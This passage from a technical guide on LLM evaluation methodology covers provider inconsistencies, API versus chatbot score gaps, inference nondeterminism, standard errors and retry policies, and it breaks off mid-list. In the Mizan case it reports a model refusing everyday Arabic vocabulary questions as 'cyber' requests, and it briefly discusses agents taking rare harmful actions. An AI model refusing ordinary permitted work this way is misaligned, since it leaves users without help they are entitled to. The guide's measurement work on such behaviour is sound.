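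Providers also served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI reports that other new models have also had early bugs that providers fixed over time. Scores from a model's first weeks therefore call for extra caution.

A comparison from August 2025 shows how quickly such faults can come and go. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120B at high reasoning effort on AIME 2025, with 32 runs per provider. These were the median scores:

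| Provider | First results | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Together.ai and three others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

CompactifAI scored 36.7% in the first results, but it sells heavily compressed versions of open models, which are better thought of as different models.

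Azure's low score came from an old version of the inference engine vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Microsoft fixed the problem within days. An evaluator who had tested gpt-oss on Azure before the fix would have published a score 13 points too low, and nobody could have reproduced it afterwards. Willison had no explanation for Amazon's score. The lost setting that Epoch AI later found on Amazon Bedrock may be the cause, but Epoch AI saw it only in requests that came through OpenRouter.

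### Request formats and chatbot interfaces

Many developers offer more than one type of API. OpenAI's Chat Completions format is the most widely supported, so it is convenient for a harness that tests many models, but models can score lower with it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and Chat Completions on tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

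Both figures come from companies with a reason to promote their own formats. A likely cause is that some formats return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn, while others drop it. This would matter most in agent tests with many turns and hardly at all on a single multiple-choice question.

Most people use chatbots through a website or an app, not an API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through APIs and chatbot websites. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026, with five trials per question. On the websites, they entered each question in a new chat in a fresh browser profile, with memory and personalization off. The researchers submitted the API and website requests within seconds of each other, so an update between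 them was unlikely to affect the result. They turned off tools such as web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they added an instruction not to search.

All seven systems were more accurate through the API than through the website, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. API answers were also more consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the website.

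Differences on individual benchmarks were much larger than the averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than on the website on a sycophancy test, which measures whether a model sides with the narrator of a personal conflict even when the story is reversed. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but trailed it 88.3% to 89.0% on the website.

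The rankings of the seven systems matched only partly, with an average correlation of 0.52, and matched least where the scores were close together. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a knowledge test with scores from 12% to 63%.

Wang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulating copies of the chatbots' system prompts, which are standing instructions from the developer, to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are higher than 3.4 because they cover only five systems and ignore which side scored better.) Changing the temperature and related sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning effort mattered in only one of the eight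 tests.

The cause of the gap remains unknown. The companies don't reveal exactly which model answers on the website, so part of the gap could come from a different model version. The study also covers only one subscription plan per company. Even so, an API score is weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave, particularly on sycophancy, where the gaps were among the largest.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

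Many APIs offer dated model names, such as `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`, which suggest that the model will stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may still change the software, the hardware or even the model behind such a name, and that third parties rarely check.

Some changes are accidents. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's postmortem:

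- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some outputs. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.
- A compiler bug interfered with the choice of the next token in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

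Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first problems with Sonnet 4 to August 5 and lists the API among the affected services. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

An outside evaluator would have had little chance of noticing. If 16% of responses were affected and each was 20 percentage points less likely to be correct, the overall score would fall by 3.2 points, which is about the standard error of a single GPQA Diamond run.

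*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Anthropic's Claude Code product in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 and reversed this on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep responses short, then removed it four days later after one of its evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic's usual tests had missed this drop before the release.

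None of these changes affected the API, so a benchmark that called the models directly would have given the same results throughout. If a benchmark used Claude Code as its scaffold, its results could have changed from week to week even though every log showed the same model name.

A provider could also substitute a cheaper model on purpose for a fraction of requests. Statistical tests on many responses can detect this, though no single response would reveal it. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. The method wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of responses came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 setups tested. *AgentProv* (2026) cautions that tests based on text can wrongly flag an honest provider that has only added its own system prompt,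 and instead compares which tools the model chooses.

Token probabilities are a more sensitive signal of changes to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used them to detect a change as small as one step of additional training, but only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints its researchers could reach returned these probabilities.

### Picking a server and recording it

The developer's own API is usually the best reference for an open model, since the developer knows which engine, template and settings the model needs. But Epoch AI notes that developers' APIs often offer weaker data security than third-party providers do, and a private test loses its value if its questions leak into training data.

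A reasonable compromise for a private test is to run a public benchmark on both services first, with the same settings. If the scores, response lengths and stop reasons match, the evaluator can run the private items on the third party's service. The public benchmark should resemble the private one, because a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal faults in tool calling, which Willison notes is especially easy for a provider to get wrong. A match on 198 questions would also leave smaller faults undetected.

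Evaluators with enough hardware can run an open model themselves, which keeps the questions private and gives them control over the engine. They then have to avoid the template and default-setting mistakes that providers make.

It helps to set a router to use one provider and turn off automatic switching to others, but this doesn't make the results repeatable. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models label sentences from British political manifestos 100 times each through OpenRouter, at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual providers. The same task was perfectly repeatable on the researchers' own hardware.

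Pape and colleagues recommend different records for each kind of access:

| Access | What to record |
|---|---|
| Own hardware | Engine and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, chat template, generation settings and speed optimizations |
| One provider | Provider, exact model name, date, all API parameters, and any version or system fingerprint in the response |
| Router | Router and API version, routing rules, the provider and model that answered each request, and whether retries or fallbacks were on |

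An evaluator should also record the API type and, for a chatbot, the subscription plan and the state of memory and tools. Many papers omit even basic details. Among 2,257 papers that ran open models locally and shared no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the inference engine.

Logging the exact start and end times of a run, as well as the date, lets an evaluator match a cluster of errors to an outage and rerun only the affected items. For example, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records an outage on June 16, 2026, in which about 10% of requests to the affected models failed over roughly two hours.

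## Measuring variation between identical runs

Two runs of the same test usually give different scores, even with the same provider, the same settings and no outage. An evaluator needs to know how large that difference normally is before interpreting a gap between two models or two harness settings.

Some of the variation is deliberate. At a temperature above 0, the software draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model has calculated. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time, but often it isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The most common text appeared 78 times.

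### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

These differences have the same cause as those between inference engines, which is that rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a machine rounds every total to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

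The order of addition can also change the result in the number formats that models run on. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

The same prompt can go through a different order of additions at a busy time than at a quiet one, because servers save money by processing requests together in batches, which are larger at busy times. When the batch is large, each core of the GPU (the chip that does the calculations) can work through whole sums by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum between several cores and combines the partial results at the end.

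Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results identical down to the last bit. This counts against the explanation, which many people had accepted, that outputs vary because GPU cores finish in a random order. A server would normally return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but an evaluator controls only some of those requests.

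Sending one request at a time does not guarantee identical outputs, even on the evaluator's own hardware. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that one prompt running alone on an Nvidia H100 could still produce different texts because of a default software component for the attention calculation. The variation disappeared when they turned that component off.

The near-tie in the H100 test came at the 280th token. One candidate's raw score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step in BF16 at that size, and another candidate overtook it. Yuan and colleagues show a similar case, in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

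All 1,000 texts about Feynman began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 texts gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The texts split further at later points where the top candidate tokens were almost equally likely, resulting in 80 versions.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that one different token in an agent test can lead to a different search query or code edit, which changes what the model sees next. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, compared two runs at temperature 0 that were equivalent up to the end of the first attempt. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. On one project, the pass rate fell from 30% to zero.

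The overall score is much more stable than the results on individual tasks, because many of the changes cancel out. If each of the 113 changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the two overall scores would typically differ by about 11 tasks, or 1.1 percentage points. Results for single projects, with about 20 tasks each, are too noisy to interpret from one run.

### How far hardware and precision move a score

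Yuan and colleagues measured how much temperature-0 results change from one machine setup to another. They ran four open models on math and programming benchmarks in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated everything in BF16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format that rounds more finely) and in FP32. The table shows standard deviations across the 12 configurations for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

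| Measurement | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, accuracy on AIME 2024 | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Reasoning model, accuracy on MATH500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Reasoning model, output length on AIME 2024 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Chat model, accuracy on AIME 2024 | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| Chat model, output length on AIME 2024 | 211 tokens | 48 tokens | 0 |

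The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" reported in the study's abstract is a standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst results. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the full figure of 9.15 points is equivalent to fewer than three problems. It was also estimated from only 12 results, which makes it uncertain by about two points either way. The study's other reasoning model varied more in FP16 than in BF16 on the same test. The AIME results therefore show that scores on a small test can vary by several points, but they can't show exactly how much each format contributes.

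On the 500 problems of MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's BF16 outputs diverged somewhere, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point. Most of the differences either led to the same final answer or canceled out across problems. Output length is less forgiving. A difference of 9,000 tokens can decide whether a response fits under the output cap, and it can swamp the savings claimed for a method that is supposed to shorten reasoning. (The study later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

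*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities varied to a similar degree in all four models tested, one of which was a reasoning model, although the results above could suggest that reasoning models are more exposed to rounding errors than others. The researchers tested the models, which had 8 to 12 billion parameters, on four types of chip. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. The variation was also similar across four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

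What mattered was the probability of the token. Variation was negligible near 0 or 1 and substantial between about 0.2 and 0.8. This follows from the way models turn raw scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the raw scores. If the tokens are tied, raising *z*₁ by 0.125, the size of the change in the H100 example, moves *p*₁ from 50% to 53.1%. If the first token already has a probability of 99%, lowering its score by the same amount takes it only to 98.9%.

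If one model's benchmark score varies more than another's, the cause is therefore probably longer answers or more near-ties between possible next tokens, rather than less stable arithmetic. This fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose reasoning models wrote much longer outputs. Fu and colleagues suggest that evaluators might be able to estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run. This would save many repeat runs, but they haven't yet shown that the estimate predicts changes in benchmark scores.

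The two studies found opposite effects of batch size, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues used one GPU, changed the accompanying prompts, and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues held the batch size fixed while changing the type and number of GPUs, and found more variation in smaller batches. Neither study identifies a batch size that is safe in general.

An older case shows how large a batch effect can look. In the Hugging Face forum thread *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user trying to reproduce leaderboard results reported an F1 of 0.206 on DROP at batch size 2 and 0.1464 at batch size 8. The leaderboard's staff replied that they always used a batch size of 1 and knew that batch size changed the scores of generated answers. Nobody in the thread identified the cause. If the user ran the full benchmark, rounding alone is unlikely to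 explain the gap, because random changes should mostly cancel out across DROP's more than 9,000 questions. A bug in batch handling would better explain a consistent drop. When a score moves this much with batch size, an evaluator should compare the raw outputs before attributing the change to floating-point arithmetic.

### The standard error of a score

Even a perfectly repeatable run leaves uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If each item counts as right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items is

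$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or three percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 77% plus or minus about six points. Halving the width of that interval would require four times as many questions.

The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups. DROP asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

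### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A gets 152 of 198 items right and model B gets 138, a lead of 7.1 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of just over three points. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, about 4.4 points. The 95% interval would run from −1.6 to 15.8 points, so B could plausibly be the better model.

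But both models answered the same questions, and the item-level results contain more information than the totals:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 132 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 40 |

The models agree on 172 of the 198 items, and those items don't show which model is better. A paired comparison scores each item 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average is still 7.1 points, but its standard error is the standard deviation of the 198 scores divided by √198, or 2.5 points. The interval now runs from about 2 to 12 points and excludes zero.

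Pairing helps whenever two models tend to get the same questions wrong, as they usually do. It requires no extra runs, but the evaluator needs each model's result on every question, and published leaderboards often give only totals. Pairing also works for comparing one model under two harness settings, such as two limits on output length.

Even paired tests can miss real differences between models on small benchmarks. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that a paired test would need a true difference of 13.2 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or 7.5 points if each model answered every question ten times. These numbers depend on his assumptions about how difficult the questions are and how similarly the models perform on them, but most one-point leads on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, look meaningless by this standard.

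### What repeated runs can reduce

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the randomness in a model's answer to a given question, which it calls prediction noise, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With *K* answers per question, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

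Only the second term shrinks as *K* grows. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between answers is 1/6. On a 198-item test, this gives the following standard errors:

| Answers per item | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points |
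| 4 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| No limit | 2.1 points |

The first few repeats provide most of the benefit. The evaluator should average each item's scores across runs, then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. Treating ten runs as 1,980 independent items would give a standard error of 1.1 points, half the correct figure.

Data noise doesn't matter when an evaluator cares only about one fixed set of questions, for example when testing whether a new stop sequence changes the score on a particular benchmark. Repeated runs can then make the remaining random error as small as the budget allows, but they can't remove a systematic fault. The colon rule that cut off GSM8K answers would have lowered the score in every run.

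Averaging also reduces the effect of hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran their DeepSeek-Qwen model on AIME 2024 at a temperature of 0.7 on six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation of the average score between configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 points with 64.

Agent tests need repeated runs even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation. For Qwen3-32B with one scaffold, variation between runs was 0.7% at temperature 0.6 and 1.2% at temperature 0.

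### Making the output repeatable

Fixing the seed is the easiest remedy, but it controls only the sequence of random numbers that the software uses to choose tokens. Rounding errors can still change which token a random number picks. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which divide the range from 0 to 1 at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. A random number of 0.301 picks the third token, but if a rounding error moves the second boundary from 0.300 to 0.302, the same number picks the second token. At temperature 0 the software draws no random numbers, so the seed has no effect. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that OpenAI offers a seed setting but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs.

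Higher precision makes rounding errors much smaller, but Yuan and colleagues report that running a model in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Neither method guarantees identical outputs, and up to 3.4% of the texts still diverged with LayerCast.

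Batch-invariant kernels deal with the cause directly. A kernel is a small program that performs one type of calculation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang inference engine adopted the kernels, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% in SGLang.

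More recent systems use ordinary kernels wherever they can and control the shape of the batch instead. *CoRun* (2026) fills the empty places in a batch with padding so that its shape never changes. BlockLock, built by Qi and colleagues, gives a protected request the same position in a batch of fixed dimensions, whatever else is running. In their tests, vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled response time, while BlockLock added 5% to 7%. Their version of CoRun took over three times as long as ordinary batching, but they ran only four requests in a system with 256 places, which is close to CoRun's worst case. BlockLock's guarantee holds only for one batch size on one hardware and software setup, and Qi and colleagues haven't tested BlockLock on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

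All of these methods except setting the seed require control of the server. An evaluator who uses a commercial API usually has to rely on repeated runs, which multiply the cost but work with any provider.

### Whether repeatable output is the right goal

Joshi and colleagues argue that evaluators shouldn't aim for identical output by default. A language model can give a range of answers, and a test that always records the same one hides how often the others occur. Users who run the model at a normal temperature will see those other answers, including rare harmful ones. Joshi and colleagues prefer two looser goals, keeping the frequencies of different outputs stable and keeping their meaning stable.

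Miller argues against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and at temperature 1 its chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature 0, it always gets right the questions it answered correctly more than half the time at temperature 1, and always gets the others wrong, so its score rises to 75%. The run looks more precise, but its score overstates how often a user at temperature 1 would get a correct answer.

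This is a good argument against judging a model by one answer at temperature 0, but a much weaker one against deterministic kernels. An evaluator can use such kernels at a normal temperature and give each repeat a different seed, provided the software ties the random numbers to the request, as CoRun does. The answers then vary as they would for users, but the evaluator can still reproduce any of them exactly. This is particularly useful for debugging a harness, because any change in an output after a code edit must come from the edit.

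## Retrying failed calls

An evaluator who runs every item ten times gives each item the same number of chances. A retry happens only when something has gone wrong, so some items and some models get more chances than others. Three different acts go by that name:

- The harness resends a request that never reached the model, for example because the provider's server was overloaded.
- The harness redraws a response. The model answered, but the answer was unreadable or a refusal, so the harness asks again.
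- The harness reruns a whole task from the start, including the steps that had gone well.

Resending a failed request normally leaves the model's chance of success unchanged, while sampling a new response can raise it. The effect of rerunning a task depends on why the first run failed.

Retries can also be nested. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, part of the Inspect documentation, notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic client packages each retry twice by default, within each attempt the harness makes. If the harness also allows two retries, it can send up to nine requests to get one response.

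### What redrawing does to a score

Suppose that on each attempt a model gives a correct answer with probability *c* and an invalid one with probability *f*. The rest of its answers are readable but wrong. The harness allows *R* retries and uses them only after an invalid answer. The model is right on the first attempt with probability *c*. To be right on the second, it must first give an invalid answer, so the probability is *fc*, and for the third it is *f*²*c*. The total is

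$$c + fc + f^2c + \dots + f^Rc = c\,\frac{1-f^{R+1}}{1-f}$$

For a model with *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2, this gives:

| Retries allowed | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.0% |
| 3 | 62.4% |
| No limit | 62.5% |

The limit, *c*/(1 − *f*), is the score the harness would get by dropping invalid answers from the denominator. But coverage stays at 100%, so readers can't tell from the published result that the harness discarded a fifth of the model's answers.

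One retry can reverse a ranking. Consider a hypothetical second model that is correct 55% of the time and invalid 2% of the time. It leads the first model 55% to 50% without retries but trails 56.1% to 60% with one retry.

The formula assumes that all items are equally likely to produce an invalid answer, which is rarely true. Suppose half the items never produce one and have *c* = 0.7, while the other half have *f* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.3. The averages are still *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2, but one retry raises the score only to 56%, and unlimited retries raise it to 60%. If the model gives invalid answers on the same fifth of the items every time, retries don't help. An evaluator therefore can't use the formula to correct someone else's published score, and needs the log of first responses instead.

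### Events that count if they happen once

Some measurements count an event if it occurs in any of several attempts. If the probability per attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that it never occurs in *K* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the probability that it occurs at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 1% and *K* = 90, this is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

Agent tests need to resend failed requests because even rare server faults affect many runs. If an agent makes 90 model calls and each has a 1% chance of a fault, about 60% of runs will hit at least one. The same arithmetic can make a model's rare behavior look common. If an agent takes a harmful action in one run out of 100, there is about a 60% chance of seeing it at least once in 90 runs, and a report that gives only the 60% is misleading. Attack success rates also rise with the number of attempts, because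 they count a harmful request as successful if at least one response complies.

A harness that retries only refusals can accidentally inflate measured compliance. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time. With four retries, it has five chances to comply, and measured compliance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Retries can only raise the measured rate, because the harness never retries after the model complies. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model always refuses a particular request, retries don't change the result.

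### How failed calls became bad decisions in MANGO Arena

A harness that gives up on a call still has to record something, and *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) describes a test in which the harness recorded a decision the model had never made. Four agents running on the same model each manage one company in a supply chain: a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. In each of 12 periods, every company except the supplier orders goods from the next one in the chain, and the supplier decides how much to produce. The main measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A high ratio means the company turns small changes in demand into large swings in its orders. The environment also counts rule violations, such as orders a company can't pay for.

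Each of three models played six games, making 288 decisions. In the first round, which had an output cap of 4,000 tokens and allowed up to five retries, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's calls and eight of GPT-6 Luna's still failed. GLM 5.3 Flash had no failures. The environment treated each failed call as an order for zero units and logged it as a rule violation, which inflated both measures. The 22 false violations would have made DeepSeek appear to break the rules far more often than the other models. When Amar excluded failed calls, DeepSeek had one violation and GLM had seven.

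The two models' calls failed for different reasons. Luna had exceeded an account limit of 20 requests per minute, and these errors stopped once the harness stayed within it. DeepSeek's outputs had been cut off at the token cap. For a second round, Amar raised the cap to 12,000 tokens, lengthened the waits between retries and ran fewer calls in parallel. Luna then had one failure, a malformed output, and DeepSeek had seven. In each of the seven, DeepSeek used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and wrote no answer. Amar doubts that a larger cap would help, because these were ordinary prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

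Amar groups all of these together as API failures, but only Luna's eight rate-limit errors came from outside the model. A company that let DeepSeek run its factory would also get no order in the periods when DeepSeek's calls failed, so those failures belong in its results. But they shouldn't be mixed with the orders it chose to place, and Amar recommends reporting separately how many times an agent made no decision.

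The second round raised another problem. In half of the games, a fire stops the supplier's production for three periods. Amar had first blamed failed calls for Luna's results in the first round, but Luna's games with the fire had no failed calls in either round. The prompts, settings and seeds were also the same. (The seed here fixes customer demand, not the model's choice of tokens.) The bullwhip ratios still differed enormously:

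| Seed | Factory, round 1 | Factory, round 2 | Supplier, round 1 | Supplier, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |
| Mean | 59.5 | 99.4 | 36.2 | 85.4 |

In the second round, the fire seemed to increase the factory's average ratio about sixfold, from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first round, the ratio barely changed, from 63.6 without the fire to 59.5 with it. Failed calls may have inflated the first-round ratio without the fire, since all eight of Luna's failed calls occurred in games without it, but they can't explain the differences in the table. Amar now calls the original explanation incomplete. A supply chain magnifies small differences in early orders, so the same model facing the same demand can produce a calm game or a chaotic one.

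Some findings held in both rounds. For example, DeepSeek's orders varied more than those of a textbook ordering rule at every company, with and without the fire. But three seeds were far too few to measure how a model reacts to a fire.

This also makes rerunning a game a poor way to repair it. The new result could fall anywhere in a very wide range, and an evaluator who reruns only the games that look wrong will bias the results toward what they expected.

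### Four written retry policies

Evaluators who publish their retry rules mostly agree that server faults call for another attempt. They disagree about bad answers.

*HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tests whether models can write input for particle physics software. It repeats calls that end in quota errors, server errors, timeouts or missing responses. It never uses the content of a response as a reason to retry, so a malformed response is scored as a failure. The results include a model only once it has a valid record for all 31 tasks.

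Four calls to one model, Sarvam-105B, returned error code 400 and no output. Singh and Vempati repeated them with the same prompts and settings. They describe the new responses as repeated measurements, not recovered ones, because the provider's outputs vary even at temperature 0. A 400 code usually means that the request itself is invalid, which resending wouldn't fix. The repeats succeeded, so a temporary fault seems more likely here.

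The rule is a good default, but "missing response" needs a careful definition. DeepSeek's seven failures in MANGO Arena also contained no text, and a harness that classed them as missing would keep retrying the call until the model happened to answer.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) use retries in *Mizan*, a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, to find out why a response is empty. The first attempt is capped at 2,048 tokens. After an empty response or a temporary error, the harness retries up to twice with a cap of 8,192 tokens and logs every recovery. An answer under the larger cap suggests that the model ran out of tokens on the first attempt.

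Claude Fable 5 returned nothing on the same seven items in three runs, even with the larger cap. A check through Anthropic's own API showed that all seven were refusals in the category "cyber", although the questions were about everyday words such as *khosh* ("good"). If the refusals had been random, some retries would probably have produced an answer. The benchmark scores the refusals as failures and also reports them separately.

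Mizan's rule has the side effect of retrying some models that run out of tokens but not others. A model that uses up 2,048 tokens on hidden reasoning returns an empty response and is retried with four times as many tokens. A model that writes its reasoning in the visible text and is cut off at the same point isn't retried, because its response isn't empty.

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) redraws invalid answers. The benchmark asks a model for a random value, such as a draw from a Poisson distribution, 100 times per problem and compares the results with the true distribution. If the extractor finds no value in an answer, a second model tries to find one. The harness skips a draw if five consecutive retries produce no valid answer.

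With this many retries, even very unreliable models end up with few missing answers. A model that gives invalid answers half the time would fail six independent attempts in a row only 1.6% of the time. Abaskohi and colleagues therefore report separately how often each model fails to return a valid answer, which makes the policy much easier to defend. Retrying could still distort the distribution the benchmark is meant to measure. The output cap is 64 tokens, so if a model's longer numbers are cut off more often, redrawing will favor its shorter ones.

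Evaluators also need a rule for when to rerun a whole task. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write and revise their own scaffolds for a set of puzzle games. They allowed a rerun only when the controlling software, the connection to the provider or the game service had failed. They counted syntax errors and misuse of the game's interface as the model's own results.

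They also checked whether recovered runs affected the finding that the scaffolds improved more on the games used for development than on new games. With all games included, the difference was 5.62 points (95% interval 1.78 to 9.77). Without the games in which the software had to recover from an execution failure, it was 4.21 points (95% interval −0.05 to 8.87). The estimate is similar, but the evidence for a difference is weaker because the interval now includes zero.

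Evaluators have to set such rules before anyone sees the scores. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged scaffold ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an evaluator who ran it twice and kept the better result would gain about 2.3 points on average.

### Is resending really neutral?

Khurdi (2026) argues in *No Task Fails Every Time* that some retries are harmless. The study runs agents repeatedly on office tasks to measure how often they damage a company's database, so hidden retries could distort its main result. Khurdi searched the code for every place where an error could disappear and found 76 places that handled errors, 24 of them silently.

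One serious fault was that after any error, the harness reran the whole task up to five times with a new seed and kept the last run. Khurdi called this hidden resampling and limited the harness to one attempt.

Khurdi left a second retry in place. The software that calls the model makes up to three attempts per request, and Khurdi gives three reasons why this doesn't bias the results:

1. The retries happen within a run, so each run is still one draw from the system under test, which includes this software.
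2. If all three attempts fail, the harness records an error, so no failed run disappears.
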